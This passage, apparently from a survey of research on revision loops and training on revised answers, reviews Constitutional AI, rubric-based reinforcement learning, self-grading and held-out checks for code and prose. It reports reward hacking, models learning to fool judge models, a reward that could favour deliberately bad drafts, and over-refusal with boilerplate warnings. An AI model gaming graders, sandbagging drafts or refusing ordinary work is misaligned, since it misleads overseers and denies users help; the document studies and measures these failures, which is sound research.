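Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Drift No More?*. In their main writing task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage under a system prompt that required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and a word limit on every turn. Over eight turns, the user made requests that worked against these rules, such as asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote.

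They measured drift by comparing the model with GPT-4.1. At each turn *t*, both models assign probabilities to possible next tokens, *q*(*t*) for the model under test and *p*(*t*) for GPT-4.1. The drift *D*(*t*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they separate:

```
D(t) = KL( q(t) || p(t) )
```

Drift did not keep growing. To estimate the level at which it settled, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

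```
D(t+1) - D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise
settled level = -a / b
```

For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* = 29.2 and *b* = −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. With reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6, the level fell to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative *b* as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays. But *b* would also be negative if drift varied at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. In that case *b* would be −1, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was −1.05, so the data support a stable level of drift but not a force that corrects it.

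A stable level can also be bad. In DriftBench, Flash-Lite's adherence levelled off too, but only after it dropped at turn 2. Divergence from GPT-4.1 does not measure compliance, since a model can phrase things differently and still follow every rule.

The only evidence that a reminder restored compliance is one worked example. Llama 3.1 8B met its word limit at turn 1, exceeded it at turns 2 and 3, and met it again at turn 4 after a reminder. The printed passages are much shorter than their stated word counts, so they are probably abridged or illustrative. In a separate experiment, models played customers in simulated conversations with a service agent. Reminders of the customer's goal reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's average score for alignment with the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

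Dongre and colleagues' reminders may have produced better results than DriftBench's checkpoints because restating the rules made them the latest instruction at that turn. In DriftBench, the user went back to asking for improvements after each checkpoint, and the judge scored only the final proposal. A model that gives too much weight to the latest message would recover right after a reminder and drift again at the next request. Dongre and colleagues did see drift resume in some conversations after a reminder. To find out whether a reminder's effect lasts, an evaluator would have to check the original constraints again after the user has made further requests.

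## Training a model on revised answers

A revision that breaks the original task in a conversation damages one text. Developers also train models on revised answers, and those models can then reproduce the revisions' flaws in answers that nobody revised.

This kind of training is called fine-tuning. For each example, the developer takes the user's original prompt *x* and the revised answer *y*, and adjusts the model to make *y* more probable. If the tokens of the answer are *y*(1), *y*(2) and so on, training minimises:

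```
loss = - Σ log P( y(t) | x, y(1), ..., y(t-1) )
```

The first draft and the critique do not appear in this formula, so the model learns to give the revised answer straight away. But the data doesn't mark which parts of that answer were improvements, so the model also learns the reviser's accidental changes and mannerisms.

Suppose 30% of the revised answers end by telling the user to consult a professional, whether or not the question calls for it. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a well-fitted model will end about 30% of similar answers this way. In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the closing advice raises the score even slightly, it can spread to nearly every answer.

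A model trained on revised answers can also pick up habits from the reviser's instructions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Mistral model on such answers. The reviser had instructions to use only the critique, which covered a single principle, and to keep the answer short and clear. A model trained on these answers would probably learn to follow the principle, but also to keep its answers short even when a question needs a long one.

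### Constitutional AI

The best-known version of this training comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that declines harmful requests, without having people label harmful answers. People supplied only a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. The first stage has four steps:

1. **Sample an answer.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
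2. **Critique it.** The same model receives an instruction based on one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and describes what is harmful in its answer.
3. **Revise it.** The model rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with a newly drawn principle.
4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers train a fresh model, which has so far learned only to predict text, on the revisions from all the rounds.

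The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 in which people had picked the more helpful answer. They trained a preference model on the combined set to score answers, then trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that score highly.

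"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" scored every version of the answers with preference models trained only on human judgments. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The paper warns that such scores become less reliable at the high end.

Part of the fall in helpfulness was intended, because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often harmful. For example, a refusal is less helpful to someone who asks how to steal groceries. The scores combine this loss with the loss of useful content that a harmless answer could have kept, so we can't tell from them how many revisions broke a legitimate requirement.

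To preserve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues also trained the model on two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 harmless prompts. These answers made up about 27% of the training examples, and the rest were revisions, four for each of 182,831 harmful prompts. Crowdworkers still found the fine-tuned model less helpful than models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. Because the training methods differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the revisions.

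The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In a printed example about stealing from a grocery store, the second revision already included a statement that theft is illegal, yet the third critique was that the response should mention this. According to the fourth critique, talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the conversation mentions no child. The fourth revision omitted the statement. The training data included every round of revision, so it could contain unhelpful changes like this one.

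Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. For large models, a plain request to revise worked about as well as a critique followed by a revision. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from the general instruction to remove harmful content, and less from the details of the critique.

After too much reinforcement learning, models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model correctly said no and then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 principles to produce the labels. They also limited the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, because the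 judging model gave probabilities near 0% or 100% when it reasoned before choosing.

Bai and colleagues also have evidence that this training doesn't teach a model to shut conversations down. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and the final model almost never was. It was also less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. An earlier Anthropic model had often given canned refusals, which they attribute to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers.

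The comparison somewhat favored the new model because the researchers told evaluators to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless, and the older model's training data predated this instruction. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from revised answers without becoming evasive.

### A flaw that spread in a smaller model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Zhang first fine-tuned Llama on about 10,000 revised answers, without mixing in ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers, and Zhang trained the model directly on 5,000 of these choices.

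The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the drop came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. Refusals of toxic questions, which Zhang gives as the cause, are unlikely to explain much of the drop because MT-Bench mainly contains ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics.

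At the end of some answers, the trained model also thanked the user, wished them a great day, offered further help, and then repeated nearly the same lines over and over. Zhang found that many of the final revisions in the training data contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences.

This is the clearest case of a model learning a flaw in revisions as a habit, and the habit was worse than the original flaw. A row of emojis is a small blemish in one answer, and a grader checking for harm would have no reason to object to it. But Zhang did not retrain the model on cleaned revisions, so the diagnosis is untested. The second stage of training may also have contributed, since the repetition appeared in the final model.

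Training on revisions from small models can teach more serious flaws. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to detect harm when critiquing their own answers, and some critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often detected the harm but added a warning and left the harmful content in place. A model fine-tuned on those revisions could learn to give dangerous instructions with a warning attached.

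### Training on a rubric score

Reinforcement learning can produce unwanted behavior without any written revisions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to raise a rubric score without using drafts or critiques. The training changes the model itself, so its answers to the same question change from one checkpoint to the next.

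Each medical or scientific question had its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge model sets *g* = 1 for each criterion that it finds to hold, and *g* = 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights *w* describe what an answer should have, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid:

```
reward = [ Σ(w>0) w·g  +  Σ(w<0) |w|·(1 - g) ]  /  Σ |w|
```

All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for naming particular facts and one point for containing no false statements. A revision that adds three points' worth of facts and one false statement gains two points overall, which raises its reward by 0.2.

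Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies, which played no part in the training, judged the answers on the same rubrics. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

```
exploitation rate =  weight of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges reject
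                     ----------------------------------------------------------------------
                                   weight of all newly credited criteria
```

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credits, so 65% does not mean that two thirds of the total reward was undeserved. The rate can also rise because genuine gains have run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that answers got worse late in training. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316.

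The most common error, about a third of the wrong credits, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion asked for a recommendation and the reason for it, the judge might give full credit for the recommendation alone. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A better judge did not fix what the rubrics left out. After training with the strong judge in medicine, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the base model, the one before training, on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

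| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. This fits the trade-off mechanism, in which work on the graded qualities damages the others, but the researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

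The size of the disagreement depends partly on how the judges without the rubric were instructed. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubrics give more weight to penalising faults. Of 718 HealthBench questions on which both ways of judging produced a winner, the judges without the rubric chose the base model on 57%. The training runs were not repeated with different random seeds, so chance could have affected the figures.

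The researchers also propose a way to decide when to stop training without outside judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then measure how probable those same answers would be if the model had not seen it. When this probability stops rising relative to the probability with the rubric, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this happened within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. But the judges also used the rubric to score answers, so this method cannot detect damage to anything the rubric omits.

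In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect more directly by adding a known bias to the grade. They gave a bonus of 0.5 on the rubric score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell.

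Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised Qwen3-4B's score on it from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The model found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. In those cases, training for good answers also made the irrelevant feature more common, much as fine-tuning on revised answers teaches a model whatever those answers share. The evidence for this pattern comes from only the six settings where reward hacking appeared.

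Even in the run without a planted bias, the model's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing that was not part of the grade, fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

### Training on a model's own judgments

Some developers let a model grade its own answers to save the cost of an outside judge. Zhou (2026) studied this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The model made several separate attempts at each problem, rather than revising a draft, and judged them without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected.

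After two rounds, Qwen3-4B accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not rise significantly, so the self-assigned grade caused the inflation.

Training did not make correct answers noticeably rarer, so this is reward hacking without a net loss on the original task. But the wrong answers became harder to detect. A larger model from the same family and models from two other companies also accepted more of them. Training against three judges at once, and rewarding only answers that all three accepted, did not help. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

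The selection formula's terms show when this danger is greatest. As before, *p* is the share of correct answers and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass, but this judge also rejects a share *m* of the correct ones:

```
pass rate       = p(1 - m) + (1 - p) f
pass rate - p   = (1 - p) f - p·m   ≤   1 - p
```

The grade can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. At an accuracy of *p* = 0.20, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. The accuracy was artificially low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points. With Gemma 3 12B, a model from another company, three of five training runs showed the inflation.

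The judge's false acceptance rate was 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. When Zhou used a related method as the training grade, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, the inflation did not appear. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself and each problem had a single answer to compare, unlike an essay or a medical explanation.

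### Later training for revision

In Constitutional AI, developers use revision only to prepare the training data, and the finished model answers directly. Many later methods train the model to revise its own work when it answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several that use reinforcement learning, including SCoRe, S²R and ReVISE, and concludes that they work because of feedback on the final outcome. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to prefer individual steps that correct a mistake over steps that continue from it.

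A response can have a correct final answer and still be flawed in other ways. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models attempt mathematics and programming problems, told them whether each attempt was correct, and had them revise it. They kept only the revisions with correct final answers. Training on 6,000 of these examples raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 49.8% to 57.6%.

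However, part of the training taught the model to write out the first attempt, a sentence announcing a new one, and the revision, so its answers became extremely long. A second phase trained it to produce the improved reasoning directly, which roughly halved the length of its answers and raised accuracy to 60.3%. The check on the final answer had not covered length, and the problem was visible only because He and colleagues measured length separately.

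Rewarding improvement creates a different risk. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a draft, reflect on it and revise it. A judge model scores the draft and the revision against 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If the draft scores *R*₁ and the revision a higher *R*₂, each between −1 and 1, the reward is:

```
R1 + R2 + 10 (R2 - R1)  =  11·R2 - 9·R1
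```

The minus sign means a worse draft earns more. A perfect draft left at the same score earns 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision earns 20. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing bad drafts on purpose. Dineen and colleagues' safety tests cover only the text after the reflection, so they would not detect this. The formula alone doesn't prove that the model wrote bad drafts on purpose.

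Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard against this incentive in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. Their reward compares the revision with the model's own draft, but it also compares the draft with an answer from the untrained model and penalises the draft if it is worse. They trained five models to draft, critique and revise under whatever list of principles a user supplies. On principles absent from training, a judge model rated the trained models' answers better than those of untrained models given a revision prompt in 67% to 87% of comparisons. In a comparison based on one of the five models, the method also beat a model trained with Constitutional AI.

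Both projects also measured effects outside the training grade. Dineen and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, then tested whether the model wrongly refused harmless ones and whether it could still reason. They report that the rate of false refusals fell by up to 6.6% and that accuracy on reasoning tasks held steady or improved. Bell and colleagues found no significant change in the overall refusal rate and no increase in social bias. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded stayed at 7.5% when the model had no special instructions.

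Bell and colleagues' models gave final answers averaging 568 tokens, twice as long as the answers from prompted revision, even though the reward penalised long outputs and the training judge had instructions not to reward length. The preference for the new answers remained when the researchers compared only cases where the new answer was shorter, so length alone does not explain it. However, their main judge assessed how well answers followed the supplied principles, so a revision that introduced a factual error might not be penalised if no principle covered accuracy.

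Newer training on a constitution can also skip revision. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model answers questions with the constitution in its prompt, and a filter keeps only answers and reasoning consistent with the constitution. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge model that checks answers against the constitution. The training data also include mathematics, programming and, in the second stage, general chat, much as Bai and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful answers.

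The tests of refusals, reasoning, bias and length compare finished models. To find out how much harm comes from the revisions themselves, researchers would have to check each draft and its revision against the same requirements, as Kumar and colleagues did with writing instructions. They could then train one model on all the revisions and another on an equal number of revisions that broke none of the requirements, and compare how often each model's new answers meet them.

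## Checking revisions against requirements the loop never saw

To find out whether revision broke a requirement, an evaluator has to run the same checks on the first draft and the final version, and keep those checks out of the revision loop.

### The procedure

1. Write down the requirements before the loop starts. Include what the request only implies, and anything the draft already does right and should go on doing. Someone who writes the list after reading the result will tend to cover only what they noticed in it.
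2. Choose a check for each requirement, and try it on one version that meets the requirement and one that doesn't.
3. Give some of the checks to the loop, and keep the rest where the reviser cannot read them.
4. Run the held-out checks on the first draft and record the results.
5. Run the loop and save every version.
6. Run the same held-out checks on the final version. Each requirement is now either kept, newly broken, newly met or never met.

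For the bank function, held-out tests would show the refusal of overdrafts as newly broken and the refusal of negative amounts as never met.

The split in step 3 determines what the held-out checks can detect. If the loop uses one test of a requirement and the evaluator holds out another, failing the held-out test suggests that the reviser fitted its work to the visible one. To measure damage to an ungraded requirement, the evaluator has to hold out every test of it. SpecBench's held-out tests partly serve both purposes, because they combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time.

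The drawback of holding out a requirement is that the loop gets no signal when a revision breaks it. A team can limit this problem by holding out different requirements on different tasks and by running the held-out checks on every result before anyone uses it.

### A worked example with 100 revisions

Suppose a team revises 100 drafts and holds out one requirement for each. The grade rises for 80 drafts and stays the same for 20.

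| Held-out requirement | Grade rose | Grade stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Newly broken | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Newly met | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Never met | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The table gives several different rates:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many final versions fail? | (12 + 14) / 100 | 26% |
| How many revisions that raised the grade were violating revisions? | 9 / 80 | 11% |
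| When the draft met the requirement and the grade rose, how often did it break? | 9 / (54 + 9) | 14% |
| When the draft failed the requirement and the grade rose, how often did revision fix it? | 5 / (5 + 12) | 29% |
| What was the net change where the grade rose? | (5 − 9) / 80 | −5 points |

A team that tested only the final versions would count 26 failures and might attribute all of them to the loop, although 14 were already in the drafts. Reporting only the net change would understate the harm, because five repairs offset most of the nine breaks. The 14% figure is the best estimate of the risk to a sound draft, since it excludes drafts that had already failed.

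Where the grade stayed the same, revision broke 3 of 17 sound drafts, or 18%. That is no lower than the 14% (9 out of 63), so these figures are no evidence that pursuing the grade caused the damage. Ordinary erosion during revision could explain all of it. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 63 is about 8% to 25%.

Most real tasks have several held-out requirements, and a single bad edit can break many of them at once. The team should therefore report both the share of requirements that broke and the share of revisions that broke at least one.

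An unreliable check will also appear to find breaks where nothing changed. If a judge wrongly fails sound work 10% of the time at random, about 10% of the sound drafts that pass at first will fail when judged again. The team can measure this by checking some unrevised drafts twice and comparing how often they go from pass to fail with how often revised drafts do.

### Sources of held-out checks

| Source | What determines the right answer | Best suited to | Main weakness |
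|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | The test writer's reading of the task | Stated requirements | The writer may misread the task or demand too much |
| The old program | Its output before the revision | Behaviour that should stay the same | It preserves old bugs too |
| Edge cases from documentation | A documented rule, or the old program where its output is still right | Cases that typical examples miss | One input tests one point |
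| A judge without the rubric | A model's overall reading | Prose, and qualities that the rubric omits | Persuasive but wrong work can fool it |
| Human reviewers | Knowledge of the project or field | Unwritten standards | Cost and inconsistency |

Smith and colleagues' second test suite for student programs was an independent test of the first kind. Writing a whole suite is a lot of work, but a few well-chosen inputs can sometimes catch most of the errors that a full suite would.

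### Edge cases from a release note

*Accepted but Wrong* studies repairs made after software upgrades. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding one edge input from the release note cut this to 6.5%. Chen and colleagues got the expected answer for the extra input by running the old program on the old version of Python, Node.js or SQLite, so neither a person nor a model had to supply it. They then used further hidden inputs to determine which repairs were correct.

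The drop was similar, from 47% to 6%, on 15 groups of changes that the researchers added after first seeing the effect. However, they had written both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, so the two sets could have been similar. They therefore had a separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, write new edge inputs. It was given the requirement, the release note and one typical example, but not the program or the hidden inputs. One input from this model cut the share of wrong repairs accepted to 13%, and up to three cut it to 7%. Three of its inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without them the share was 9%.

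One precaution made the check worse. The researchers had asked the model to mark any input whose old output was no longer required, so that the check would not reject correct repairs. Removing the marked inputs raised the share of wrong repairs accepted from 7% to 15.7% and saved no correct repairs. The model had tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change.

The 41% figure depends on the particular wrong repairs tested as well as on the check. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the menu of code fragments from 405 to 1,491, the share of wrong repairs that passed on typical inputs fell to 28%, because most of the new wrong repairs were easy to catch. But the number that passed rose from 113 to 445. A team comparing two checks should therefore try both on the same faulty versions, preferably ones its own loop produced.

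The researchers then added wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 passed the edge input and 24 passed the model's inputs, but only 10 passed both. Some of the 31 that passed the edge input had a slightly wrong limit or constant. Others were wrong in a part of the changed behaviour that the input did not reach. Testing values on either side of a documented limit would catch more of these repairs than testing another input of the same kind.

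### Tests that models write for themselves

Coding agents usually write their own tests, which is easier than finding an independent author. Chen and colleagues compared these tests with the edge input by having four models choose repairs. In one condition, each model first wrote its own test inputs, and the old program again supplied the expected outputs. The model could see the inputs used in the check and could revise its choice once if the repair failed. The table shows how many wrong repairs passed out of 456 attempts per condition.

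| Model | Typical inputs | Plus the model's own | Plus the edge input | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 49 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

The models' own inputs reduced the number of wrong repairs in every row, but no reduction was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The edge input's effect was significant for all three open models. It worked even though the models could see it while revising, perhaps because they had only one chance to adapt to it.

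Weaker models wrote fewer usable tests. GPT-5.6-luna produced at least one valid test input for 71 of the 73 tasks, and Qwen3-8B did so for 30. The precaution that had weakened the separate writer's inputs also weakened GPT-5.6-luna's own. Across the whole menu, 15.3% of wrong repairs passed its tests with the precaution and 5.4% without it.

The evidence that a model that misreads a release note writes tests that share the misreading is weak. On the 21 tasks where every model had written a valid test, models' tests accepted 16% of their own wrong repairs and 19% of other models'. Tests from the strongest model worked best for nearly every repairer. This suggests that the test writer's capability matters more than whether it is a different model from the repairer, though the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results and had few wrong repairs in each group.

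Tests become riskier when the model also supplies the expected answers. In a later experiment, models wrote whole programs along with tests that specified the expected outputs. These tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Revising against such tests can damage correct code, which probably happened to Qwen in Tao and colleagues' repair experiment.

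Some wrong programs passed both the typical input and the model's own tests. The edge input caught 8 of the 9 from gpt-oss-20b, 5 of the 10 from qwen3.6 and 4 of the 15 from GPT-5.6-luna. It was also less effective on GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs in general.

### The old program as the answer key

After an upgrade, the program usually has to produce the same results as before, so its old output is the right answer even in the cases that changed, but in bug repair the old output is wrong in exactly the cases that need fixing.

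Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should add two numbers but subtracts the second when the first is 10. A tool that generates tests from the program's current behaviour will produce a useful test that 5 plus 5 equals 10, but also a test that 10 plus 8 equals 2, which a correct patch will fail.

Their method, UnsatGuided, is meant to remove such tests. It adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns the repair tool after each. If the tool can no longer find a patch within a time limit, the new test probably contradicts the developers' own tests, and UnsatGuided discards it. A test that records the bug can still remain if the developers' tests do not cover the part of the bug it records.

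UnsatGuided was tested on 224 Java bugs with Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions in code. Nopol produced patches for 42 of them. Generated tests revealed new breakage in 19 of these patches and incomplete fixes in 13, with some patches in both groups. UnsatGuided reduced the new breakage in 16 of the 19 cases and removed it in 6. It made two of the incomplete fixes better and two worse, and left the other nine unchanged.

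This makes tests of old behaviour well suited to catching violating revisions, because they check what the earlier version got right. They are little help in judging whether the revision completed the task, and they also miss some new breakage. Manual inspection showed that another 14 of the 42 patches were wrong, although none of the generated tests had failed on them. By the same kind of inspection, UnsatGuided raised the number of correct patches only from two to three.

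Another approach avoids the need for an answer key by looking only for behaviour that is wrong in any program. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, made small random changes to existing test inputs, which gave them between 452 and 31,904 new tests per bug. They then looked for crashes and memory errors. Their tool, Opad, scores a patch by the number of tests that the old version passes and the patched version fails:

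```
O = | tests the old version passes  ∩  tests the patched version fails |
```

Opad rejects any patch with a score above zero. It makes the same comparison as the procedure above, counting only newly broken behaviour. It ignores tests that both versions fail, because a correct patch for one bug need not fix the program's other bugs.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75%) from four repair tools. Its crash tests probably worked well on these patches because many of them deleted code, including safety checks. A revision that returns the wrong number without crashing would pass. Rejecting bad patches rarely led to good ones. With Opad's help, one of the tools found correct patches for 12 bugs instead of 11.

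### Automatic detectors for overfitted patches

Researchers have also built detectors that predict whether a finished patch is correct. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* compares several of them on two sets of patches that repair tools produce in normal use, where most patches are wrong. The larger set has 819 patches from ten older tools, and 16% of those patches are correct. The smaller set has 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair, and 37% of them are correct.

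The table shows two detectors with opposite weaknesses. Invalidator runs extra tests, while LLM4PatchCorrect asks a language model to classify the patch.

| Detector | Patches from | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator | Older tools | 92% | 35% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 12% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Older tools | 45% | 87% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 77% |

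Of the patches that LLM4PatchCorrect accepted, 40% of those from the older tools and 49% of those from RepairLLaMA were correct, up from 16% and 37% before filtering. Most of the accepted patches in both groups were still wrong.

The researchers also compared the detectors with picking patches at random. If a bug has *N* patches, of which *K* are correct, the chance that a developer who reads *n* of them finds a correct one is:

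```
1 - C(N - K, n) / C(N, n)
```

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten patches, two of them correct, a developer has to read eight to have at least a 95% chance of finding a correct one. If a detector kept both correct patches and three wrong ones, the developer would find a correct one within four, so the detector would be worth using. But on the older tools' patches, reading at random was at least as good as each detector for 71% to 96% of the bugs. Detectors often rejected every correct patch, and most bugs had few patches to read.

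This comparison is slightly biased against the detectors. It covers only the 45 of 92 bugs that had at least one correct patch. For 16 of those, every patch was correct, so a detector could at best tie. It also leaves out the 47 bugs with no correct patch, where the right answer was to reject every patch. When a loop returns a single result, the user has to decide whether to trust it, and the rates in the table are more relevant to that decision than the number of patches read. Those rates do not support using any of these detectors as the only check.

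### Judges that the loop did not use

For prose, the evaluator can have a second judge model assess the revision without the loop's rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it usually preferred the model from before training.

A second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that after enough training against a judge that reasons before scoring, Llama 3.1 8B produced answers that fooled stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Zhou found that a model trained on its own verdicts also became better at deceiving models from other companies.

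Adding judges does not improve checking in proportion to their number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one, nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent information as two. In another, a judge approved a response that consisted of a single colon. An evaluator can test for this second failure by mixing in empty, irrelevant or deliberately damaged answers and counting how many the judge accepts.

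It is also safer to ask the judge about one requirement at a time, with the first draft and the revision unlabeled and in random order. A judge asked only which version is better may let an improvement elsewhere outweigh a broken requirement.

### Human reviewers

A program's maintainers know requirements that no test covers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch into the project or ask for changes, without knowing who had written it.

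The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these, which shows how much merge decisions vary. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents still scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the benchmark's tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are equally strict with AI and human patches of the same quality, and it depends on the small sample of human patches.

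The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the second clearly describes a violating revision. Poor code, such as a new function in the wrong style, may break a project's conventions without damaging anything the earlier version got right. The result is therefore a loose upper limit on the damage that the tests missed.

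METR's agents had one attempt each and got no feedback from reviewers, so the study does not measure the effect of a revision loop. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. A reviewer could still apply the same method to the first and last versions from a loop.

Human labels need to be tested for noise, like any other check. DriftBench's raters reported very different numbers of violations, but they labelled different sets of proposals. Having two raters label some of the same items would show how much of such a gap comes from the raters.

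### Checks that reject correct work

A failed held-out test may mean the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the OpenAI model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

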